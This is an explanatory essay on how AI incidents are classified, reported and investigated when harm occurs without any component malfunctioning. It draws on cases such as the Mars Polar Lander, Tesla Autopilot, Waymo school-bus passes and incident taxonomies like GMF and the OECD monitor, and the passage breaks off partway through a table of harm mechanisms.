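# Classifying AI harms that occur when every component works to specification

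## What it means for harm to occur when nothing has malfunctioned

Harm without malfunction is harm that occurs even though every component of a system met its specification. Safety engineers have long seen such cases in spacecraft and chemical plants, and similar cases now occur in artificial intelligence (AI). The cause may be a design choice, a missing requirement, or interactions among working components and people. These cases are difficult for anyone who keeps an incident database, drafts a reporting rule or investigates accidents, because most accident analysis starts by looking for the part that broke.

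The standard illustration is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. A review board appointed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the project, concluded in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the probable cause was a premature shutdown of the descent engines. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not exclude other causes, but it had little doubt about this one.

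Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The flight software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. It sampled each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the movement made the sensors give a brief false signal. Engineers knew about this signal from tests. A false signal that lasted 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two positive readings, and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never would.

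The software stored the false touchdown. About a minute later, at 40 metres, it began to act on the sensor data. It first checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position, and since the false signal had stopped by then, every sensor passed. But nothing had reset the stored value, so the software shut down the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

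JPL's board found a system-level requirement that use of the sensor data should not begin until 12 metres above the surface, a height the project later changed to 40. The requirement was meant to guard against failed sensors and passing false signals, but its text mentioned neither danger. Engineers left that sentence out when they carried the system requirements over into the software requirements specification, which governed the programming. Short accounts of the loss tend to claim that no requirement told the software to ignore the signal, and that is nearly right. The software met the requirements that remained, which called for regular sampling, a check for bad sensors at the moment of enabling, and a landing event after two consecutive positive readings from a good sensor.

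Testing followed the same document. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) records that neither the software specification nor the test plans required anyone to check immunity to such signals. The project did one leg-deployment test with the flight software running, but a wiring error hid the sensors' response, and nobody repeated the test after technicians fixed the wiring. The flaw came to light only after the loss, when an engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines cut out later.

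### The basic terms

A component is any part of the system under study, whether hardware, software, a trained model or a person with an assigned task. Its specification is the stated or agreed account of what it should do, including any error rate the parties accepted in advance. A component malfunctions when it departs from its specification.

This follows the engineering usage in *Engineering a Safer World* by Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who defines failure relative to a requirement. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance. She also accepts the awkward corollary that nothing can fail where nobody has stated or assumed a requirement. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its requirements over time and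 under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. A chemical plant that consistently makes its product while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood is therefore reliable but unsafe.

Whether anything malfunctioned depends on which system is being judged and against which specification. Leveson counts the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an accident in which the legs and the software both performed correctly, but JPL's board wrote that the software "was not properly implemented". The judgements differ because the program met the software specification but not the system requirement above it. People are components too, and somebody was responsible for carrying the system requirements into the software specification. If the system is only the spacecraft, nothing malfunctioned, but if it is the whole project, that person's work did.

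An incident is an event in which AI contributed to harm. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident, and a near miss is an event that almost became one. Leveson discusses a ferry accident that illustrates these distinctions outside AI. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The open doors were the hazard. A few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed safely with its doors open, which was a near miss. Harm covers more in AI than in shipping. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), a study of hazard analysis for AI, uses a definition on which a loss occurs whenever someone disregards or violates a value that a stakeholder holds.

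Engineers also distinguish verification, which is checking whether they built the system right, from validation, which is checking whether they built the right system (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026, *Unsafe at any AUC*). The lander's software went through a good deal of verification. Testers simulated a sensor stuck permanently on, and the software correctly ignored it, which gave the engineers confidence. But they needed someone to ask a validation question, whether two positive readings at any point in the descent should count as a landing. Kroll and colleagues add that neither verification nor validation usually captures how the parts will behave together in real use.

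### Four routes to harm

Harm occurs without a malfunction most plainly when a requirement is missing or wrong. Kroll and colleagues describe a machine learning model that helped allocate extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used each patient's healthcare costs as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not see that using costs had introduced it. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

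Harm can also come from an unsafe interaction between parts that each work correctly. In October 2025 an AI system that scans school security cameras for guns flagged a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who had been eating a bag of Doritos. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal did not know about the cancellation, and the police became involved, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. Officers pointed guns at the student, handcuffed him and searched him. Spokespeople for the district and for Omnilert, the company behind the system, told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the technology had worked as intended. Both had an interest in saying so, but it may well be true of the detector, and even of the reviewers, who quickly reached the right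 conclusion. There was no dependable way for their decision to reach everyone who might act on the alert.

The detector did raise a false alarm, though, and whether that counts as a malfunction depends on a further route: an error rate accepted in advance. Suppose that an agency buys a model to screen benefit claims, and the contract allows it to be wrong in 1% of cases. Over two million decisions, a model that performs exactly as agreed will make

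2,000,000 × 0.01 = 20,000

wrong ones. None of the 20,000 is a departure from the specification. Nor need the errors fall evenly. If 100,000 of the claims come from one group and the model is wrong about 10% of them, that group bears 10,000 of the errors. The other 1.9 million claims share the remaining 10,000, a rate of about 0.5%, and the overall figure is still 1%. An average also limits what an investigator can learn from a single case. If the true rate were 1.5%, the model would be malfunctioning and would make 30,000 errors, but no inspection of one wrongly refused claim could show whether it belonged to the agreed 20,000 or to the excess.

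A working system can also do harm in an unsuitable setting. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls this "integration harm" when it is unintended. Rismani and colleagues studied a model, under development in the Netherlands, that estimates the risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in pre-term infants. If a hospital installed it unchanged on a ward for older children, every calculation would run as before, but the warnings could mislead the doctors. A real case is the first flight of the Ariane 5 launcher in 1996, which Leveson describes in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. The launcher reused guidance software from Ariane 4, including a function that Ariane 5 did not need. When that function met an unexpected input value, the main guidance computer and its backup shut down, as their designers had intended for a random hardware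 fault. The launcher veered off course and exploded.

Many cases have more than one of these causes. Ariane 5 involved both a missing requirement and an unsuitable setting, and Kenwood involved both a false alarm and a breakdown in communication. A database that allows only one cause per record will therefore force its staff to choose between causes even when the facts do not settle the choice.

### What "to specification" means for a trained model

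Engineers could compare the Mars lander's software requirements with its code. This is rarely possible with trained models, because for most inputs nobody has written down what the model should do. Developers instead choose example data and an objective, run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it does well on that objective, and measure the result on test cases, so the data and test scores take the place of a specification.

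"It worked to specification" can mean that the model met a written requirement, that it scored within an agreed tolerance, or that it did what its developer intended. A healthcare model that predicts costs accurately meets a requirement to predict costs, and it may also score well on a test of cost prediction. But its developers meant it to find the patients who most needed care, and it did not do that well enough. Under the definition of specification given above, written requirements and agreed tolerances count but unstated intentions do not, so the healthcare case is harm without malfunction. By the same reasoning, the statement that "the technology worked as intended" is little help in classifying the Kenwood case without the requirement or the accepted rate of false alarms.

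Test scores are the weakest of the three as evidence of safety. Kroll and colleagues argue that benchmark results, including those for "fairness", "safety" or "alignment", describe a component. They consider good scores necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish that the deployed system is safe. They apply the same argument to the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, which can look like single components with few interactions but involve many parts, inputs and human judgements.

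How well the idea of a specification fits depends on the model. Besides the sepsis warning, which leaves the decision to a clinician, Rismani and colleagues examined a system that learns by trial and error to set insulin doses automatically, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Doctors can say fairly precisely what a dangerous insulin dose is, but nobody can define a correct storyboard image that way, and people disagree about which images do harm. System safety methods grew up around technologies such as aircraft, where everyone agrees that a crash is a loss. Where that agreement is missing, Leveson's corollary that there is no failure without a requirement becomes a problem, because a developer who specifies very little can hardly ever be said to have shipped a malfunctioning product.

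### From interacting failures to no failure at all

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea that disaster can be a normal product of a system, and he published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises his theory, which rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately see or understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others. In a system with both, small failures combine and spread faster than operators can understand them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because this tendency is built into the system, without claiming that they are frequent.

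Perrow's accidents begin with failures, often trivial ones, that interact, though writers on AI sometimes cite him for the broader claim that accidents happen with nothing broken. Dulac and colleagues point this out and add that parts in full working order can also interact unsafely. However, Perrow and Leveson differ less than they seem to. RVS's *Perrow's `System Accidents'* notes that Perrow counts design as a component, along with equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment. A bad design can therefore be the component that failed, as it would be in the case of the Mars lander.

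Perrow disagrees more sharply with Dulac and colleagues about what to do. He concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic, since each added safeguard also adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues accept the argument against backup devices but reply that designers have other ways to make a system safer, such as simplifying it, loosening the links between its parts or removing the hazard.

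It is harder to say how often accidents happen with no failure at all. In her study of five spacecraft losses, Leveson wrote that in most cases the components operated according to their specifications. The losses of Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander fit that description. But two of the others began with ordinary mistakes, even though she chose the cases to illustrate system accidents. A file for Mars Climate Orbiter gave thruster data in English units instead of metric ones, and an engineer entered a wrong constant into the software of a Titan rocket.

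### Reporting, classifying and investigating

Harm without malfunction creates one problem for reporting an incident and another for classifying it. If the rules for reporting to a regulator or database cover only malfunctions, a school district that believes its detector worked has nothing to report. Classifying an incident means labeling its record from an incident taxonomy, a fixed set of categories used to count and compare records. Someone classifying the Kenwood incident would have to choose between the labels "false detection" and "failure to pass on a message".

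Investigating an event means gathering evidence about why it happened, which takes far more work than labelling it. The Mars board had 15 members and about three months. It could study the code, and engineers repeated the leg deployment on a similar lander in a vacuum chamber. People can dispute the cause of even a single AI alert. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way the student held it, but an inspector general later concluded that the student's hand movement had set off the alert, as The Banner reported.

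People now take four views of how to handle such cases. Some think an incident requires a failed part, and that the task is to find it. Others would record harm whatever caused it. Others want a full investigation of each serious AI accident, like those the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) conducts for aviation. Leveson and those who follow her would use STAMP, her accident model, to examine the whole system of control. STAMP treats accidents as the result of inadequate control over a system's behaviour. A person can hold more than one of these views, and might want every harm recorded but only the worst ones investigated.

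## The view that an incident needs a failed part

Many engineers and regulators take an incident as a sign that some part of a system failed, and they look for that part. They have good reasons. An engineer who suspects a part can recreate the conditions of the accident to see whether it malfunctions, then change it to see whether the problem stops. Explanations based on a company's culture or a system's complexity rarely allow such a clean test. Identifying a fault also lets people know what to repair and, usually, who should repair it.

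Looking for a fault also guards against an easy excuse. A company whose product has done harm has a strong incentive to say that the product worked as intended, as spokespeople did after police handcuffed the student at Kenwood High School, but an investigator who expects to find a fault will keep looking.

AI incidents often involve a failed part. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argued that debates about AI policy tend to assume that the systems work and then ask whether people use them ethically. Many systems on the market do not do what their sellers promise. Some attempt the impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. Others have engineering faults, such as bad designs, bad implementations and missing safety features. Others break down after release, when they meet unfamiliar conditions, an attacker or an unanticipated interaction, and in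 some cases the seller exaggerated what the product could do. Focusing on whether systems work also has a practical advantage, according to the paper, because consumer protection and product liability law already deal with products that do not.

MiDAS, an automated system that Michigan used from 2013 to 2015 to detect false unemployment claims, shows how large such a failure can be. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases in which the system had found fraud without human involvement and concluded that about 93% of those findings were wrong. In a case like that, it makes sense to look for a failed part before looking for subtle interactions among sound ones.

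Raji and colleagues use "failure" to cover bad designs as well as malfunctions. The healthcare model that used costs as a measure of illness would be a design failure in their scheme, although it met its specification. Anyone who thinks that an incident needs a failed part therefore has to decide whether a design can be that part. If it can't, the healthcare case is not an incident. But if designs count, investigators will be able to trace almost any harm to a failed part, because somebody could nearly always have designed the system differently. The word "failed" will then no longer separate one kind of case from another.

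### How GMF infers a cause

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms, has an incident taxonomy called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) that takes the wider reading. Pittaras and McGregor presented it at a workshop in February 2023, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. Aviation has long had mandatory incident reporting that comes with analytical findings. The AI database depends mostly on news stories, which seldom explain what went wrong inside the system, so GMF provides a method for making an informed guess about the cause.

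It has three sets of labels. The first covers the system's goal, such as "Face Recognition". The second covers the methods and technologies behind it, such as "Transformer Neural Network". The third covers technical causes of failure, such as "Concept Drift", which means that the patterns a model learned have since changed. The annotator works through the sets in this order because goals are nearly always known, methods are often known, and causes usually need expert judgement.

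Pittaras and McGregor illustrate this with a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated the post into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The annotator reads the news reports and gives the incident the goal "Translation", then retrieves earlier incidents with the same goal, including gender stereotypes in Google Translate and a Chinese app that produced a racial slur. The annotator infers the methods from those records, a news report that Facebook had moved to neural networks, and expert knowledge of translation systems. The annotator then searches for incidents that share both the goal and the methods, and uses their recorded causes to choose likely causes for the new one, in this case "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data".

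The annotator links each label to the passages that support it, explains the reasoning in a comment, and adds a confidence tag. The tag is "known" if the label is nearly certain to apply, and "potential" if the annotator has above-average confidence but is not sure.

In the pilot, researchers and engineers with doctoral-level expertise labelled 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the database at the time. They tagged 48.68% of the labels as known and 51.32% as potential. The even split probably flatters the part of GMF that matters most here. Pittaras and McGregor report averages of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes per incident, which gives

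41 × (1.20 + 2.43 + 3.78) ≈ 304

labels in all, of which about 148 were known. Some 49 of the 304 were goals. If the annotators were sure of every goal, then only about 99 of the other 255 labels were known, or 39%. The share for failure causes alone may have been lower still.

GMF could classify many harms that occur without a malfunction. Pittaras and McGregor write that a technical failure can lie in a system's design or specifications as well as in its construction, and annotators can create new labels when the existing ones do not fit. They could label the healthcare model's failure as a badly chosen target, and that of a sepsis model installed on the wrong ward as a mismatch between its training data and its patients. Annotators can also give an incident more than one cause, and they give nearly four on average.

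However, GMF has no field for whether anything departed from its specification. "Limited Training Data" can apply to a translation system whether or not it makes more errors than its developers accepted. These labels therefore can't be used to count harms that occurred without a malfunction.

Causes outside the technology are even harder to record. An annotator could label the false alarm at Kenwood, but GMF's technical causes do not cover a cancellation that never reached the principal. In the Facebook case, no label refers to the decision to arrest a man based on a machine translation. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledged that they had labelled incidents as machine learning engineers would, and planned to bring in experts in governance and human factors. The database still applies GMF, and the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* now describes it as covering "technological and process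 factors", but the three fields listed under it are known goal, known technology and known technical failure.

Annotators who infer a fault from similar incidents assume that events that look alike from outside have similar causes. This can bias them towards a familiar fault when a new incident has a different one.

### What US recall law means by "defect"

Road vehicle regulators in the United States also look for a fault, but the law lets them find one without taking the vehicle apart. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a manufacturer that learns of a safety-related defect must notify the owners and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and repair the vehicles for free. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall itself.

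The Act's definition of a defect is nearly circular, since it includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". The word "performance" matters most for software, because a vehicle can perform badly with every part intact. The Act also defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk from a vehicle's design, construction or performance.

In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court considered a case about truck wheels that broke. General Motors blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks, often with camper bodies. The court held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures caused by misuse the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen. It excluded ordinary wear with age. It also held that the government need not identify the engineering fault behind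 the failures, since a poor record in use can be enough.

So recall law requires a failure of performance, but nobody has to show which part was responsible. The law also concerns whole classes of vehicles, so a single crash will seldom prove a defect. In September 2016, NHTSA issued guidance that applied these rules to automated driving. The guidance treated software as vehicle equipment and warned that a system that lets drivers hand over control may pose an unreasonable risk if it does not allow for inattentive drivers who suddenly have to take control back.

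### The Williston crash

When NHTSA published that guidance, it was already investigating such a case. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 miles per hour near Williston, Florida, when a lorry turned left across its path. The car's driver had switched on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. Neither he nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer, and he died.

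NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the automatic emergency braking, or any incident in which the systems had not performed as designed. The industry's emergency braking systems at the time mainly addressed rear-end collisions and could not reliably deal with a vehicle crossing the road ahead. NHTSA considered misuse, but noted that Tesla had taken inattentive drivers into account during development and that the lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds. It added the usual proviso that closing an inquiry is not a finding that no defect exists.

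In September 2017 the NTSB, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, agreed that Tesla had not designed the system to detect a lorry crossing the car's path. In its statement of probable cause, it named the lorry driver, who failed to give way, and the car's driver, who was inattentive because he relied too heavily on the automation. It also named Autopilot's "operational design" as a contributing factor, because it had allowed the car's driver to stop paying attention for long periods. Autopilot checked for attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. It was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time it detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds.

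The two agencies agreed almost entirely about what the car did. A strict search for a failed part would end with the two drivers, counted as components, because each departed from what the road rules or the owner's manual required. That conclusion is true, and someone could act on it, but it leaves out the feature of the car that made one driver's lapse so easy. The NTSB wanted manufacturers to find better ways to sense whether a driver is paying attention, and to stop drivers from using such systems in conditions the systems were not built for.

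NHTSA later reached a similar position through the law of defects. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. This counted as a defect without anything in the car having to break. The recall went back to early Model S cars, including the type that crashed at Williston. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but issued a software update with more prominent alerts and more checks on drivers' attention.

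The statute did not change between 2017 and 2023, but NHTSA gathered more evidence. By 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a part. The term "defect" can therefore cover a design, given enough cases, though here that took more than seven years from the Williston crash. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, into whether Tesla's update had been adequate, because drivers had continued to crash after receiving it.

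### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, did name a fault and repair it in one case that regulators examined. On 22 September 2025, one of its driverless cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, past children who were getting off. A local television station aired video of a Waymo doing this (Michigan Public, 2025), and NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), the document that opened the evaluation, lists one media report and no crashes or injuries in a table headed "Failure Report Summary". NHTSA's staff reasoned that a fleet covering about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

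Strictly speaking, a drive past a school bus that injures nobody is at most a near miss, although both agencies call these events incidents. One point in favour of looking for defects is that NHTSA could act on such an event, which it could not have done under a rule that required harm.

Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form it used to report the recall in December. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and moved off to clear the way. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. Between 5 and 17 November they updated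 every affected car so that clearing the way no longer took precedence over staying stopped. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

This is a strong example of searching for a fault, because Waymo had a specific hypothesis, a date when the trouble began and a software change that should stop it. But the fault was not clearly in one part. Keeping out of the way of buses is sensible, and Waymo did not report that either the old feature or the new prediction method fell short of its own requirements. They may each have worked as specified, in which case this was an unsafe interaction. The driving system as a whole did fall short, because it broke traffic law, which any reasonable specification for a driverless car requires it to obey. As with the Mars lander, whether anything failed to meet its specification depends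 on whether the parts or the whole system are being judged.

Recall law does not need to settle whether a part failed. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had only to accept that the vehicles performed unsafely, and companies now routinely use recalls for unwanted driving behaviour.

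There were early signs that the school bus repair had not been enough. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district in Texas told NHTSA of five incidents in November 2025 that happened after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district had documented 19 illegal passes by late that month, and it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) records that Tanya Topka, an NHTSA official, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

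Waymo told reporters at the time that it believed its cars now handled such encounters better than human drivers. Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, said the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', though he called this a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an event in Austin shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also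 passed the bus, four of them before the worker replied, and nobody crashed.

The worker is easy to identify as the failed part here, because the worker had one question to answer and got it wrong. If the task was to answer correctly, this was a malfunction, though it may not have been if Waymo had accepted in advance that a certain share of answers would be wrong. But the worker's mistake does not explain why a single reply could set the car moving again after it had correctly stopped. Waymo could retrain or replace the worker without changing that. The NTSB has not published what the worker could see, how long the worker had to decide, or how often such answers are wrong, all of which bear on whether the problem lies with the person or the design.

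The January event also shows how the inference used in GMF could go wrong. An annotator who knew only that a Waymo had stopped for a school bus and then driven on would retrieve the previous autumn's cases, which involve the same goal and technology, and might well label the new one with the same software fault. But according to the NTSB's account, the immediate reason the car drove on was the worker's reply.

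In November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the update. NHTSA intends to find out what caused the incidents after the update.

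These figures show that the behaviour continued after the update, but the update may still have reduced it. The period after the update is much longer than the period before it. Suppose that Waymo's cars had passed 12 buses in the three months before the update and 18 in the year after it. Then 60% of the passes would have come after the update, although the monthly rate would have fallen from 4 to 1.5. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers, because NHTSA's filing marks the totals as confidential.

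Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and would welcome more discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The absence of citations is some evidence of improvement, but it is limited because schools were closed for part of that period and a citation requires someone to catch the violation. Koopman notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports in Atlanta depend on witnesses.

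NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy was adequate, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the January event or the similar ones in Austin. If the later incidents came from the fault Waymo named in 2025, then looking for a failed part was the right approach and the repair was incomplete. If they came from several sources, such as wrong answers from remote workers, then Waymo may have repaired a real fault correctly and still left its cars with other ways to pass a stopped school bus.

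## The view that harm should be recorded whatever caused it

People who want every AI harm recorded, whatever its cause, point out that the public often hears about an event within days, but the cause takes months or years to establish and sometimes never comes out. For example, more than a year after a Waymo car drove around a school bus in Atlanta, nobody disputes that the company's cars kept doing this, but investigators are still working out why. A database that includes events only after their causes are established will miss many of them.

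Outsiders have difficulty finding the cause of a harm because they can rarely inspect the model, its logs or the contract that sets an accepted error rate. They often don't know what kind of system they are dealing with. For *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025), a research fellow at CSET, sorted 200 randomly chosen incidents from the AI Incident Database. In 48 of them, she could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or had built one to do harm.

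She also describes a case in which the harm was clear long before anyone found the fault. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive under a Medicaid programme. Many lost a large share of their hours although their health had not changed. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found anything wrong until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. They then found that it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. The errors affected more than 19% of the people in the programme. A database that recorded only harms with a known fault would have had no entry for any of those affected until the lawsuit.

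Waiting to establish the cause of each harm before recording it would also distort the totals. Suppose that AI contributes to 100 harms in a year, that 60 of them involve a malfunction, and that outsiders establish the cause in one case in four. A database that accepts only proven malfunctions would hold 15 records. It would omit the 40 harms that involved no malfunction and another 45 whose malfunctions were not proven. If journalists and courts later explained half of the cases, the total would double to 30 without any change in the number of people harmed.

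### How the main definitions treat malfunction

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published its definition of an AI incident in May 2024. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain legal rights, or property, communities or the environment. If such harm has not occurred but could plausibly follow, the event is an AI hazard.

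The definition lists development, use and malfunction as alternatives, so a malfunction is enough but not necessary. The American healthcare model that predicted costs qualifies through both its development and its use. The definition also includes a "series of events", which matters because unequal care over several years doesn't happen at a single moment.

The OECD applies this definition to the news without needing to know why a harm occurred. Its monitor takes in clusters of articles about the same event, and about 1,000 clusters a day concern AI. One language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the label that most of its articles received.

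Because this process is fast, its entries can miss later findings. The monitor gathers articles for four days after an event and writes its summary when it adds the event. The OECD warns that articles published later are likely to become separate events. An inspector general's finding about a false gun alarm, for example, will normally come out well after four days, so the original entry would keep the account given at the time.

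The AI Incident Database has a stricter test of the AI's role. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated". In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain that a system is implicated if it played an important role in the chain of events, even if other causes mattered more. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Atherton and McGregor state that a system can be implicated without proof of a technical defect. They also count the operators and workflows around a model as part of the AI system.

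The Kenwood incident easily passes this test, because without the alert the police would have had no reason to stop the student. An editor can record it without deciding whether the false alarm fell within an accepted rate or why the cancellation never reached the principal.

A malfunction is not sufficient under these rules either. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer and nobody relies on it, editors will usually treat that as an "issue", the database's term for something close to a hazard. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event is a near harm and belongs in the database. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the event usually does not belong there, because a built-in safeguard contained the problem.

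People who hold this view still want to know that AI made a difference, which can be hard to judge. Drivers without Autopilot also fail to see lorries, so an editor with only news reports of the Williston crash would have to guess whether this driver would otherwise have been watching the road. They do not require an account of how the AI made the difference. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise defines incidents by their effects, and the OECD's reporting form, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, allows an AI system to be linked to an incident even when it functions as intended.

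### Describing an event without diagnosing it

To compare incidents in a database, analysts need to describe them consistently. CSET's AI Harm Framework, which Hoffmann and Frase (2023) introduced in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, was an early attempt to standardise these descriptions. In CSET's summary, an AI harm exists when someone or something experiences harm, or the potential for it, that is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Analysts then separate harm that occurred from harm that may occur, and tangible harm from intangible harm. Others can observe and verify tangible harm, such as a bruise from handcuffs. Intangible harm, such as the violation of a student's rights, cannot be observed directly or has no physical effect. CSET expects data on tangible harm to be more consistent because such harm is easier to detect.

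The framework lets users describe the damage in detail and add their own categories of harm, but it offers much less for describing how the damage came about. The link to the AI's behaviour is a condition that an event either meets or does not. At Kenwood, that link ran through the reviewers, the principal and the police. An analyst who calls this link "direct" includes the incident without recording the break in communication that explains it.

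The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks described in published research, has a causal taxonomy that the AI Incident Database also uses. The taxonomy covers whether a human, an AI or something else was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. These are worth knowing, and an annotator can usually work them out from a news story.

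However, the taxonomy does not suit harms that arise from interactions between people and AI systems. The detector at Kenwood raised the alarm and people acted on it, so an annotator who has to pick one responsible entity will leave out the other's role. The other two answers, "unintentional" and "after deployment", are correct but not very informative, because they would apply equally to a driverless car with a software fault and a scheduling program that does exactly what its buyer ordered and leaves staff unable to pay their rent.

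MIT's researchers now have language models apply the taxonomy to records from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts each classified 10 incidents and then settled their differences. All eight models matched the settled answers on the causal taxonomy more often than the two experts had matched each other. Ten incidents is a small sample, and the task may also be easy. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that no more than a few percent of incidents in any year arose before deployment, so a classifier that always answered "after deployment" would rarely be wrong.

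### Hoffmann's six mechanisms

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* also examines how each harm came about. CSET's analysts had applied their framework to more than 200 incidents by tracing what they call the chain of harm, the series of events between an AI system's deployment and the damage. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from patterns that recurred in these chains. She then checked the mechanisms against 200 randomly chosen incidents, because the original incidents were not a random sample and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023.

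| Mechanism | What happens | Example | Does a component have to malfunction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people | No |
| AI misuse | Users do harm with a system against its developer's intentions | Forum users who made cloned celebrity voices say hateful things | No |
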